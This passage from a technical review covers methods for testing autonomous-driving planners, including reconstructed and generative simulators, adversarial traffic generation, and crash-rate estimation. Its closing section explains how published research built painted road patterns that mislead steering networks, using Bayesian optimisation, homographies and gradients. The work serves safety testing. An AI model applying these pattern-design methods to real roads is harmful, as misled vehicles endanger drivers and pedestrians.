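| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | – | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | – | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are collision rates. The stationary vehicle is the most informative case, because a few lines of logic avoided it in over 90% of runs using the same network's detections. The planners therefore detected the vehicle but did not use that information in their paths. In the head-on case, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, so the rule was bound to fail. The correction step also moves each waypoint separately, and it sometimes pushed them apart, which made the car accelerate into the obstacle.

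The benchmark's score also rewards slower impacts. A run without a collision earns 5 points, and a run with one earns 4 × (1 − impact speed ÷ impact speed without any reaction), with a minimum of zero. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points. The best planner in the original head-on test scored 1.44, and *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) later reported 2.38.

To test whether poor images could explain the crashes, Ljungbergh and colleagues ran both planners on the original photographs and on rendered copies. For UniAD, the average error of the planned path over three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and its detection score hardly changed (0.490 against 0.489). VAD's error rose from 1.01 to 1.16 metres, and its detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. These comparisons come from the recorded path, where rendering is at its best. The staged scenarios had no photographs to compare with,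 but the planners still detected 83–100% of the inserted vehicles at 5 to 15 metres. This is good evidence that the planners could detect the obstacle, though the rendering may still have affected the planning part of the network.

The experiment included 100 runs per scenario, but all of them took place in 14 locations, which limits its scope. The renderer could not handle rain or moving pedestrians, and the other vehicle never reacted.

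### Video from a generative model

A generative simulator creates images as it runs instead of rendering them from a stored street. OmniDreams, which NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, starts from a single real image. For each later step, it receives a text description of the weather and light, a drawing from the camera's viewpoint of the lanes and of boxes marking the road users, and stored information about recent frames. A neural network then turns random noise into the next frames in two rounds of noise removal. NVIDIA's paper also mentions the Waymo World Model, a 2026 system that generates LiDAR data as well as images.

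A tester can ask for snow, add a box for another car or edit an animal into the opening image. Pedestrians move their limbs, which reconstructions handle badly. Images far from the recorded path also deteriorate much less than NuRec's. The program that moves the boxes determines whether traffic reacts. However, the four-camera version produces frames in groups of 16, and the simulator must fix everyone's movements for each group in advance. In NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison, the planner could revise its path only every 533 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 10.7 metres in that time, which seriously limits tests of late cut-ins.

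OmniDreams' video also becomes less realistic over time. Its score on a measure of the difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. The model also needs a lot of computing power. It generates 68 frames per second for one camera on a GB300, a data-centre processor, but NVIDIA needed 16 of these processors to reach 105 frames per second with four cameras.

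Generative video seems a bad choice for testing printed patterns. The lane drawing and the boxes cannot specify a pattern's colours, so the pattern has to be supplied in the opening image. The network then redraws it in every frame, with no guarantee that it stays the same. A gradient could in principle pass through the network, but the AlpaSim version sends its frames to the planner as compressed JPEG files, which interrupts the gradient and may remove fine detail.

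NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec by running four planners through the same 501 scenes in each. The planners ranked in the same order by total collisions and road departures, which the paper treats as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. That conclusion is too strong. Three of the planners were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so their order is unsurprising, and the fourth derives from OmniDreams itself. NuRec is also a reconstruction, and the planners weren't tested on the real streets.

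### When simulators disagree

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) makes a small but direct comparison with a real street. A steering network drove a Volkswagen Passat along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich at 20 km/h. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the network there separately on CARLA's own images and on images from a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction. CARLA simulated the car's motion in both cases.

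The real car completed all three runs. With CARLA's images, the network failed all three after 20–23% of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once. With the reconstructed images, it completed all three. A tester with only the CARLA result would have reported a serious fault that did not appear on the road. But even with the reconstructed images, the car was outside the corridor of the real runs at 67% of its recorded positions, by about half a metre on average. This is comparable to the 73.5 centimetres Sato and colleagues needed for a lane departure, so simulation error could easily hide a small effect of a pattern.

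The same test can also give different results in different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping model that passed on a 70-metre road with three curves in the Udacity simulator but failed on the same road in Donkey and BeamNG. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) transferred critical scenarios for a pedestrian detector between two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found that the safety verdicts frequently changed. The simulators' models of movement substantially influenced the results, so better images alone would not remove such differences.

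One practical response is to search for failures in a simulator that needs less compute, then repeat them in a more detailed one. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulators of different fidelity in this way for two driving systems, and reruns a scenario in the detailed simulator when outcomes are inconsistent. A failure that occurs in both simulators is a better candidate for a test with a real car. A failure that occurs in only one is still worth checking, because the other simulator may be wrong.

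### Matching the simulator to the question

| Kind of simulator | Questions it can answer | Questions it answers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine (CARLA) | Does the complete driving system fail when traffic, weather or a surface changes? Does the car recover over a long route? | Would the same network make this error with real camera images? |
| Replay without images (nuPlan) | Does the planner handle a cut-in if its perception is perfect? | Does a sign, poster or painted shape deceive the cameras? |
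| Replay with real images (NAVSIM) | Does a pattern in a real image change the next four seconds of the plan? | Would the car correct itself? How would other drivers react? |
| Reconstruction (NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM, AlpaSim) | Does the planner avoid a vehicle on a realistic street? Does a pattern work over an approach close to the recorded path? | What happens after a large swerve, or beside a vehicle with unseen sides? |
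| Generative video (OmniDreams) | How does a planner cope with rare weather, unusual objects or moving pedestrians? | Does an exact printed pattern work? Does the planner react within a fraction of a second? |

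## Searching for dangerous behaviour by other road users

To search for dangerous behaviour, a program describes the movements of the other road users as a set of numbers, runs the drive in a simulator, scores how badly it went for the ego vehicle, and repeatedly uses the score to choose new numbers. The methods differ mainly in how they choose these numbers. A program can easily produce a crash by making one car ram another, but plausible and avoidable crashes are harder to find.

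### How much braking a cut-in demands

Suppose a car moves into the ego vehicle's lane while travelling 5 m/s slower, and then holds its speed. The driving system takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres in that time. The ego vehicle has to lose its extra 5 m/s within what remains of the gap, which takes a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × (g − v·t)),

where v is the closing speed, g the gap at the moment of the cut-in and t the delay. A gap of 12 metres requires 25 / (2 × 9.5), or about 1.3 m/s², which is gentle braking. A gap of 3 metres requires 25 / (2 × 0.5), or 25 m/s², which no car can deliver. If the tyres allow 8 m/s², the smallest gap from which braking can still prevent the crash is 4.1 metres. A search that only counts collisions will drift towards gaps below that, because all of them succeed.

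A limit on the gap does not solve the problem, because what the other car does next matters as much. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the other car, at 15 m/s, cuts in 12 metres ahead and immediately brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The other car stops after 18.75 metres. The ego vehicle travels 10 metres before it responds and has 20.75 metres left to stop, so it must brake at 9.6 m/s², about the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt.

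### Trial and error on recorded traffic

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, searched for failures with black-box access to complete driving systems. They took six-second scenes from recorded city driving and changed the path of one nearby vehicle in each. Each trial has five steps:

1. The program chooses the vehicle's starting position and speed, and its acceleration and change of curvature at each time step, all within fixed bounds. A simple vehicle model turns these numbers into a path.
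2. The program replaces this path with the nearest one from a set of feasible paths. None of these touches another road user or the route that the human driver took in the recording.
3. It edits the LiDAR data to match. It deletes the vehicle's old points, fills in the background, and adds points at the new position, along with the blank area that the vehicle leaves behind it.
4. The driving system plans a path from the edited data, and the program scores the plan.
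5. A search algorithm uses all the scores so far to choose the next numbers.

In most of the experiments, the score was the plan's distance from the human's route plus a collision cost. For P3, one of the four systems tested, this score led to collisions in 32.0% of scenes, compared with 13.5% when the search minimised the closest distance between the two vehicles.

Bayesian optimisation was the best search algorithm. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries a path whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. On P3, it reached a collision rate of 28.5% with 75 trials per scene, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600 trials and a random search reached 14.7% with 100.

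Across the four systems, the changed vehicle raised the collision rate from 8.5–20.4% to 25.2–42.2%. In this open-loop test, each system received one second of LiDAR data and produced a five-second plan that it could not revise. A "collision" therefore means that the plan overlaps another road user, which may be why the rates were already high in the unchanged scenes.

Failures were also fairly specific to the system under attack. Scenes found by attacking another system, NMP, made P3 collide 14.0% of the time, less than half the rate for scenes found by attacking P3 itself. Testing a driving system on dangerous scenes collected with a different one may therefore make it look safer than it is.

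Editing the sensor data lets the search find a kind of failure that it would miss if it assumed perfect perception. In one scene, the program changed a bus's path, and the ego vehicle then hit a pedestrian crossing nearby.

### Training an adversary

Black-box search produces a fixed path for one scene. With reinforcement learning, the tester trains a second network, the adversary, to drive the other car. At each step, the adversary receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it and chooses steering and acceleration. It earns rewards, for example a small one for closing in on the ego vehicle and a larger one for hitting it. Training takes many drives, but afterwards the adversary can respond when the ego vehicle swerves and drive in new scenes without a new search.

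The adversary can learn any behaviour that its reward permits. When Li and colleagues controlled the other car with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, it drove into the oncoming lane. With PDM-Lite as the ego planner, the PPO car was off the road 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a car controlled by their own diffusion model. With PlanT as the ego planner, the PPO car was off the road less than the diffusion car (4.5% against 6.0%), so off-road driving is not limited to reinforcement learning.

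Adaptive stress testing, which was first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses a reward that favours plausible crashes. The tester assigns a probability to every move that the other road users can make. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the move's probability, and a drive that ends without a crash receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of moves that ends in a crash earns the highest total reward. If one crash needs three moves with a probability of 0.1 each (0.001 in total) and another needs a single move with a probability of 0.0001, the method looks for the first. The ranking depends on the assigned probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for the rare moves that matter most.

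### Gradients through the other car's motion

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, simulated 20 seconds of traffic at four steps per second. With one steering and one acceleration value per step, each adversarial car has 160 adjustable numbers, and four cars have 640. Trial and error copes badly with so many, so KING uses gradients. It minimises

cost = D + λ·R + γ·O,

where D is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversarial car, R penalises adversarial cars that come too close to each other, and O penalises driving off the road. The weights λ and γ set how much plausibility counts against danger.

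KING moves the cars with a kinematic bicycle model, the same kind of motion equations that NeuroNCAP uses, so a car's position at any moment depends on all its earlier steering and acceleration. KING can therefore use the chain rule to calculate how turning the wheel slightly at second 3 would change the distance to the ego vehicle at second 8.

The other car's movement also affects the ego vehicle indirectly, by changing what the ego vehicle detects and hence how it drives. Calculating this effect requires a gradient through the renderer and the driving model, so KING leaves it out. The ego vehicle still reacts in every simulated drive, so the omission affects only the direction of the next adjustment. Skipping this calculation also lets KING work with CARLA's cameras and LiDAR, which provide no gradients.

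With 180 seconds of computing per scenario, KING found a collision in 82.5% of 240 scenarios. The best black-box method, an evolutionary algorithm, found one in 68.3%, and random search in 66.7%. Including the indirect effect lowered KING's rate to 75.8%, because each adjustment took 3.3 seconds instead of 1.9. Bayesian optimisation, the best method in AdvSim, reached 65.0% here, slightly below random search, probably because it had many more numbers to adjust.

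KING caused failures in both AIM-BEV, which receives the true positions of other vehicles, and TransFuser, which uses a camera and LiDAR. Each model crashed on about 17% of a set of hand-designed junction routes, but KING made both crash in at least 80% of scenarios with four adversarial cars.

### Searching inside a learned traffic model

A kinematic model excludes sideways jumps but still allows many manoeuvres that no reasonable driver would attempt. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a method that models normal driving with a network trained on real recordings. The network takes the map and two seconds of past motion and gives each vehicle a probability distribution over latent vectors, which are short lists of numbers. A decoder converts the vectors of all the vehicles together into paths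 for the next six seconds. Probable vectors produce ordinary driving, including ordinary reactions to neighbouring cars.

The search starts from vectors that reproduce a recorded scene and adjusts those of all the other vehicles at once. Its loss has four terms:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

L_adv measures the other vehicles' distances to the ego vehicle and gives most weight to the vehicle and moment that are already closest, so nobody has to choose the adversary in advance. L_prior penalises improbable vectors, L_init penalises departures from the recorded scene, and L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or driving off the road.

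STRIVE needs no gradient from the planner it tests, because its traffic model contains a stand-in that the program keeps adjusting to match what the planner really does. By the end of the search, the stand-in's path and the planner's differed by about 1.2 metres. A scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes. For a rule-based planner, STRIVE raised the collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4% of scenes.

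The recordings contain no collisions, so Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the ego vehicle when L_prior was strong. They therefore almost switch L_prior off for the vehicle closest to a crash. The surrounding traffic stays ordinary, but the traffic model least constrains the driver whose behaviour most needs checking.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible sample remains. In the work of Pal and colleagues, the sample is a set of future positions for the ego vehicle and its neighbours. The same trained network can plan for the ego vehicle or drive an adversary. What changes is the energy E, a number that is low for the behaviour the tester wants:

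guided(x) ∝ traffic(x) × exp(−β·E(x)).

Here, traffic(x) is the probability of path x in ordinary traffic, and β sets the strength of the steering. In a made-up example, ordinary traffic would keep a car 3.5 metres from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and E is the squared distance from that centre. The most probable guided position is then 3.5 / (1 + 2β) metres from the centre. This is 1.75 metres when β is 0.5, on the line between the lanes, and 0.7 metres when β is 2, well inside the ego vehicle's lane.

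Real paths have too many dimensions for an exact answer, so the program corrects the denoising steps instead. From the noisy path x, the network estimates the finished path x̂. The program calculates the energy of that estimate and how it would change with x, and then takes the step

next x = denoised x − w·∇E(x̂),

where w sets the size of the correction. The network moves the path towards ordinary driving while the correction moves it towards danger. Pal and colleagues use 20 denoising steps and apply the correction near the end, when little noise remains and the estimate is reliable.

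For a cut-in, the energy is the car's average squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. For braking, it is the average squared distance by which the car gets ahead of a slower target schedule. A car too far ahead to affect the ego vehicle first brakes and then cuts in. The simulator carries out the first part of the path, the ego vehicle reacts, and the process repeats from the new positions.

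When the network acts as the planner, it can use a more elaborate sampler called DAPSE, which corrects the estimated finished path several times before adding noise back. Pal and colleagues demonstrated DAPSE on a speed-control example, but they steered the adversary with the simpler method because it has fewer settings to tune.

The paper tested two diffusion planners on 25 hand-picked nuPlan scenes, with an adversary that combined cutting in and braking. At-fault collisions rose from 4% to 23% for the established planner and to 26% for the paper's new one. On nuPlan's overall score, the new planner fell from 84.7 to 54.0 and the established one from 80.5 to 67.3. These overall scores support the paper's conclusion that a better benchmark score does not guarantee robustness. But the difference between the two planners' collision rates amounts to less than one scene, so it is no evidence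 that the new planner crashes more. Both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the other car.

### What a language prompt adds

All these methods need a starting scene. In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the tester describe one in ordinary words. They first used fixed rules to find and label risky encounters in recordings of urban junctions, such as a car going straight that meets one turning left. The system retrieves the examples most similar to the tester's description and passes them to a large language model. The model writes the scene in a small formal language, with separate parts for the road, the starting positions and the behaviours. It writes several versions, and the system keeps the one that agrees best with the others. Another program turns that version into code for highway-env, a simplified simulator without cameras or LiDAR.

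On six test scenes, the generated descriptions scored 80.2 on average for qualities such as accuracy and whether the code could run. The score was 64.8 without the checks against the request and the vote among versions.

The language model sets up the encounter, and PCASim then uses reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the adversary to make it dangerous. The adversaries caused collisions in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier method in the same simulator. That gain comes from the whole system, so it is little evidence of the prompt's value. The prompt does give testers control over the scenario, since they can ask for a temporary road closure without programming one. The resulting test may still be unfair. In one of the paper's examples, a car follows half a metre behind the ego vehicle, which can then do little to prevent a collision.

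### Plausible driving and avoidable crashes

In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) varied how hard an adversary pursued the ego vehicle in 100 scenarios. They found that harder pursuit produces more crashes and stranger driving.

| Strength of pursuit | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Adversary off the road | Distance from real driving | Impact speed |
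|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| High | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

The distance from real driving compares the spread of simulated accelerations and jerk with the spread in recordings. The paper defines this measure over all vehicles and all moments, so one reckless driver among dozens of ordinary ones may barely change it. Li and colleagues use a weaker measure, which tests only whether speeds and accelerations follow a normal distribution, so a car could pass while driving on the wrong side of the road. Testers should measure the adversary's driving separately, during the seconds before the crash.

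Learned traffic models help. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that adjusted one car's acceleration and steering directly. In both cases, the ego car followed a recorded path and did not react. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's adversary accelerated about half as hard (0.98 versus 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% versus 16.5%). The ego car could also have avoided the crash in more of these scenes (83.5% versus 73.4%).

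The studies use different methods to check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a crash. AdvSim keeps the recorded human route free of collisions, so at least one safe path always exists. STRIVE runs a second optimisation that keeps the other vehicles' paths fixed and looks for a safe and probable path for the ego vehicle. It found one in 86.8% of the crashes involving the rule-based planner, and failed most often when another car hit the ego vehicle from behind. KING has a rule-based expert drive the same scenarios, and the expert failed in about 20% of them.

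These checks can be too strict, since an optimiser or an expert may miss an escape that exists. More often, they are probably too lenient, because they use information that the ego vehicle lacks. KING's expert succeeds by predicting the adversarial cars from privileged data, and the human route in AdvSim was safe without any reaction to the new threat. In the earlier cut-in example, a gap of 6 metres requires braking at 2.1 m/s² if the driver reacts instantly, 3.6 m/s² after a half-second delay, and 12.5 m/s² after a one-second delay. An expert with advance knowledge would avoid a collision, but no real system with a one-second delay could. A fair check therefore starts the escape only after the threat is visible and a stated reaction time has passed.

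Pal and colleagues try to search for crashes that leave the ego vehicle time to react. For crossings at junctions, they aim the adversary at the position the ego vehicle will reach some steps later, because aiming at its current position produced abrupt crashes that left little chance to respond. This makes the crashes more likely to be avoidable but does not prove that any particular one was.

### From dangerous paths to camera images

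Testing a planner that uses cameras requires images of the dangerous car as well as its path, whereas paths are enough for a planner that receives perfect positions. CriticalScenes, by Theocharous and colleagues, produces such images from Gaussian-splatting reconstructions of ordinary nuScenes drives. It constructs a collision with a car following the recording car's route, and then a way to avoid it, rather than searching for the weaknesses of a particular planner.

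The program picks a point on that route 5 to 15 seconds ahead. It looks for a starting position from which another car could reach that point at 15 to 30 km/h, and times the approach so that both cars arrive at the same time. A path-planning algorithm then finds a swerve that returns to the route, or the program slows the ego vehicle so that it stops short. The program rejects rear-end crashes, as well as head-on encounters with a moving car if no swerve is possible.

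The program compares the directions from which the cameras recorded each car with those the new scene requires, to avoid showing sides the cameras never recorded. It then moves the blobs of a suitable car along the dangerous path, renders the view from every camera, and repairs the images with a generative model. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible path for the threatening car. The program rendered 259 of these, and 188 passed the automatic checks and a visual inspection.

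The detectors of two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, found the inserted car in about 96% and 95% of unobstructed views between 5 and 35 metres. Between 25 and 35 metres, they found it in only 72% and 65%. The planner may therefore detect the threat only after some of the reaction time assumed for the escape has passed.

Li and colleagues' diffusion model takes the adversarial car's front camera view as input and generates that car's future movement together with its throttle, steering and brake commands. CARLA moves the car and renders the images for the ego vehicle. The adversarial car was off the road 1.3% of the time when the model generated the commands directly, compared with 6.2% when a separate controller followed a planned path.

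The model switches on its collision-seeking term only when the two cars are close, so the adversary drives normally until then. On ten test routes, this term raised collisions from 5.7 to 20.8 per kilometre when the ego vehicle was driven by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with access to the true positions. It also raised collisions for the camera-based planners UniAD and VAD. Since even PDM-Lite crashed about every 50 metres, many of the crashes may have been unavoidable, and the collision count does not separate these from avoidable ones. The model needs 0.86 seconds per decision, which is workable only because CARLA can pause the simulation in the meantime.

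### Why a found crash gives no crash rate

STRIVE's 27.4% is how often the search succeeded, not the share of encounters in which the planner crashes. A better search would raise the figure without any change in the planner. Hanselmann and colleagues say that some of KING's scenarios are unlikely to be common in daily traffic.

To estimate a crash rate, the tester has to know how probable each tested scenario is in real traffic, p(x), and how probable it was that the test would select it, q(x). The estimate from n tests is then

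crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 cut-ins from a distribution that produces very short gaps 10,000 times as often as real traffic does. If 270 end in a crash, all of them with such gaps, the estimated rate is 0.27 / 10,000, or about one crash in 37,000 cut-ins. An error of a factor of ten in the assumed frequency of short gaps changes the answer by the same factor.

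AdvSim, KING and STRIVE cannot supply q(x), because they optimise scenarios towards a crash instead of sampling them from a known distribution. Guided diffusion samples at random, but its step-by-step correction is approximate, so its true q(x) is also unknown. Adaptive stress testing comes closer, because it reports the probability, under the tester's assumptions, of the crash it finds. However, this covers only one path to a crash, and the crash rate is the sum of the probabilities of all such paths. A single avoidable crash is still useful without a rate, because it shows a fault that engineers can examine.

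### Training on the scenarios found

Several studies trained a planner on some dangerous scenarios and tested it on others. All figures in the table are collision rates. The last column gives a comparison that shows how much of the change came from the generated scenarios.

| Study and planner | Tested on | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, P3 | AdvSim scenes, open loop | 32.0% | 17.7% | 21.1% (difficult recorded scenes instead) |
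| Rempe and colleagues, rule-based | held-out STRIVE scenes | 68.6% | 51.4% | – |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, AIM-BEV | held-out KING scenes | 100% | 28.6% | 57.1% (more ordinary data instead) |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, AIM-BEV | hand-designed junction routes | 17.5% | 8.1% | 19.5% (more ordinary data instead) |
| Theocharous and colleagues, SparseDrive | NeuroNCAP | 52.7% | 28.2% | 57.0% (extra candidate paths, no training) |
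| Theocharous and colleagues, UniAD | NeuroNCAP | 66.7% | 65.2% | – |

The comparisons make some of these results less impressive. In AdvSim, difficult scenes already in the recordings gave most of the same improvement. In KING, further training on ordinary traffic alone avoided 43% of the held-out crashes. The adversarial cars in those held-out scenarios repeat fixed paths, so a planner may avoid a crash merely by driving a little faster or slower. The hand-designed routes are better evidence because KING did not produce them. Further training on ordinary traffic didn't help on those routes, but adding KING's scenarios roughly halved the collision rate.

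NeuroNCAP, the benchmark of staged near-collisions, is also independent of the training scenarios and uses a different renderer. SparseDrive improves greatly on it, in all three types of encounter. However, Theocharous and colleagues kept the version from the second of five training rounds because closed-loop performance peaked in that round. If they measured that peak on NeuroNCAP, the only closed-loop test in the paper, the 28.2% figure is somewhat optimistic.

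UniAD learned the recommended escapes well in open loop, where its average path error on 20 held-out CriticalScenes scenarios fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. But in closed loop it crashed almost as often as before, and slightly more often in head-on and side encounters. SparseDrive's driving improved even though its path error on the same scenarios rose from 2.0 to 2.4 metres. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths, including nine evasive ones the researchers had added, whereas UniAD had to learn evasion only by changing its weights.

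Tuning a planner on dangerous scenes can make it worse at ordinary driving. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on regular and dangerous scenes together, its collision rate in regular traffic rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. They then added a second group of settings and a small network that switches to them when the traffic looks dangerous. This brought the collision rate in regular traffic back to 4.6% and kept the rate in dangerous scenes at 54.3%. The failures also showed that the planner could not change lanes, a flaw that tuning could not fix.

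In PCASim, training the ego vehicle against the adversaries reduced its collision rate from 70.8% to 39.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe the number of runs that timed out as stable, but in their figures it rose from 12 to 29 across the four types of manoeuvre. Some of the reduction in collisions may therefore come from the ego vehicle hesitating until time runs out.

The held-out scenarios of KING and STRIVE are also limited because they were found by attacking the planner before its training, and a new search might find different failures in the improved version. *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by generating new dangerous scenarios throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the driving model. A motion predictor proposes paths for another car, and CAT multiplies the probability of each path by the probability that it leads to a collision with the ego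 vehicle. For instance, a path with a probability of 0.3 and a collision probability of 0.01 scores 0.003, while a path with a probability of 0.05 and a collision probability of 0.4 scores 0.02, so the second is the better choice for training. This takes only a few predictions and no long optimisation, so CAT can repeat it as the model changes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report safer driving on held-out scenes from real recordings, both in their original form and with adversarial traffic.

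## Placing road markings in recorded video by image compositing

A program searching for a road marking that misleads a driving model needs images of each candidate as the car's camera would see it from every position along the drive. A simulator can supply these images, but it has to run a new drive for each candidate. Image compositing avoids most of these drives by inserting the marking into frames recorded earlier, with its geometry and colour corrected. The insertion follows a formula, so the program can also calculate how a small change to the marking would alter the steering.

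### Black lines, one drive per trial

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in CARLA 0.8.2 and tested the two driving models that came with the simulator, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Their program tried the lines at regularly spaced positions and angles, with 375 combinations for a pair of parallel lines. Right turns led to more serious failures than left turns or straight stretches.

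A grid like this soon becomes too large. If the two lines can have different angles, the pattern has four adjustable numbers, and Boloor, Garimella and colleagues calculated in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) that a grid would need 12,960 drives. At 20 to 40 seconds per drive, that is three to six days per scenario on one machine, though the paper estimates 45 days. The team therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which was later the best search algorithm in AdvSim.

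Its statistical model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar patterns get similar scores. In the version they used, the scores of two patterns have a correlation of 0.52 if their parameters differ by a length ℓ, and 0.14 if they differ by twice that. For any untested pattern, the process gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. The program then tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement on the best score so far, b:

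expected improvement = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it up to z. Suppose the best score so far is 10. One candidate closely resembles earlier patterns and has a predicted score of 10.5 with a σ of 0.5, so its expected improvement is 0.54. Another is unlike anything tested so far and has a predicted score of 9 with a σ of 4. Its expected improvement is 1.15, so the program tests it first even though its predicted score is lower.

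The first 400 drives used random patterns and provided the data for setting ℓ. The other 600 used patterns chosen with the formula. On left turns, right turns and straight roads, this method found more successful patterns in 1,000 drives than a grid search or a purely random search.

Boloor and colleagues compared three scores and found that the choice mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of 600 drives that stayed safe under each score, where a lower share means a more effective search.

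| Score to maximise | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 18.2% | 99% | 72.2% |
| Distance from the normal path | 64.6% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Sum of absolute steering differences | 0.2% | 22.7% | 0% |

Summing the steering angles fails when the car recovers, because the swerve and the correction cancel out. On the straight road, a car that swerved and then steered back had nearly the same total as a car on an ordinary drive. Summing the absolute differences from the ordinary drive counts both movements, but it doesn't let the tester choose which way the car swerves. As with crashes found by a search, these percentages are not failure rates for black lines in general.

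To understand why right turns failed, Boloor and colleagues traced the imitation network's strongest activations back to the pixels that caused them. On a normal right turn, these pixels lay along the double yellow line, and the network steered right (+0.58). When the black lines were added, the pixels lay on those lines, and the network steered left (−0.18). On a normal left turn, the pixels lay along the kerb, and the network steered left (−0.24). The researchers suspect that the network mistook the black lines for a kerb. This is plausible, but they examined only one frame for each case.

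A search can also aim for a particular wrong route. At a three-way junction, the program minimised the difference between the car's steering and the steering recorded on that route. A run counted as a success only if the car took the route without an infraction. A car that should have turned right went straight in 25.9% of runs, but turned left in only 1.4%. No pattern caused a left turn when the car should have gone straight.

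### From a rectangle to a camera image

Yang and colleagues attacked CARLA's imitation network with painted rectangles and cut the number of simulated drives from 1,000 to 61. Their program draws the rectangles on a canvas of 400 by 400 pixels, which is a top view of a stretch of road. For each rectangle k, a mask Mₖ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. At the edge, the mask is the fraction of the pixel that the rectangle covers, which avoids jagged outlines. Rectangles painted later cover earlier ones, so the visible share of rectangle k is

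Vₖ = Mₖ × Π (1 − Mⱼ), over all rectangles j painted after k.

The paper's printed formula has V instead of M inside the brackets. The two versions agree for one or two rectangles. But if two rectangles fully cover a pixel and the edge of a third rectangle covers half of it, the printed version gives weights that add up to 1.25. The difference can affect only edge pixels where at least three rectangles overlap.

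The program next applies a homography, the mapping between a flat surface and its image in a camera. It multiplies the image position (x, y, 1) by a 3 × 3 matrix to get (u, v, w), and the matching canvas point is (u/w, v/w). Dividing by w produces the perspective. For example, if a level camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 400 pixels, a stripe five metres long fills 60 rows of the image when it begins five metres ahead, but only 6 rows when it begins 20 metres ahead.

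Every frame needs its own matrix because the camera moves. Only the ratios between the nine entries matter, which leaves eight unknowns. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs would be enough in principle. Yang and colleagues used 60 pairs to reduce the effect of measurement errors. To get them, they painted five coloured dots on the canvas, repeated the drive and located the dots in each frame, using different dots in each of 12 runs per recorded drive. The method relies on the car following the same path every time. On a real road, a tester would have to calibrate the camera and measure the car's movement accurately instead.

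Lighting and the camera's processing also make paint on the canvas appear a different colour in the image. The program approximates the colour in the image with the linear formula C·x + b, where x is the paint's colour as red, green and blue values, C is a 3 × 3 matrix and b is a fixed offset. To estimate C and b, the researchers painted the whole canvas in one strong colour, recorded a drive, and repeated this with 22 colours. They used the same C and b for all frames.

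The program can now calculate the colour of every image pixel n:

image(n) = (1 − Σ Vₖ) · road(n) + Σ Vₖ · (C·xₖ + b),

where road(n) is the recorded colour and each Vₖ is the value at the canvas point that the pixel shows. Suppose the road has a brightness of 120 at one pixel, the mask is 0.75 there, and the paint appears in the image with a brightness of 40. The new brightness is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 40 = 60.

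### Gradients for colour and shape

The search looks for the rectangles that most change the network's steering. For a swerve to the right, its loss is

loss = −Σ (steering with the pattern − steering without it),

added up over all frames, with positive values for steering to the right. For a swerve to the left, the sign is reversed. Backpropagation through the network gives g(n), the effect on the loss of a small brightness change at pixel n.

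The gradient for colour follows from the blending formula. In the example pixel, paint that appears one unit brighter raises the pixel's brightness by 0.75, so the pixel contributes 0.75 × g(n). The program adds these contributions over all pixels and frames, then multiplies the sum by the transpose of C to convert the gradient for the apparent colour into the gradient for the paint's colour.

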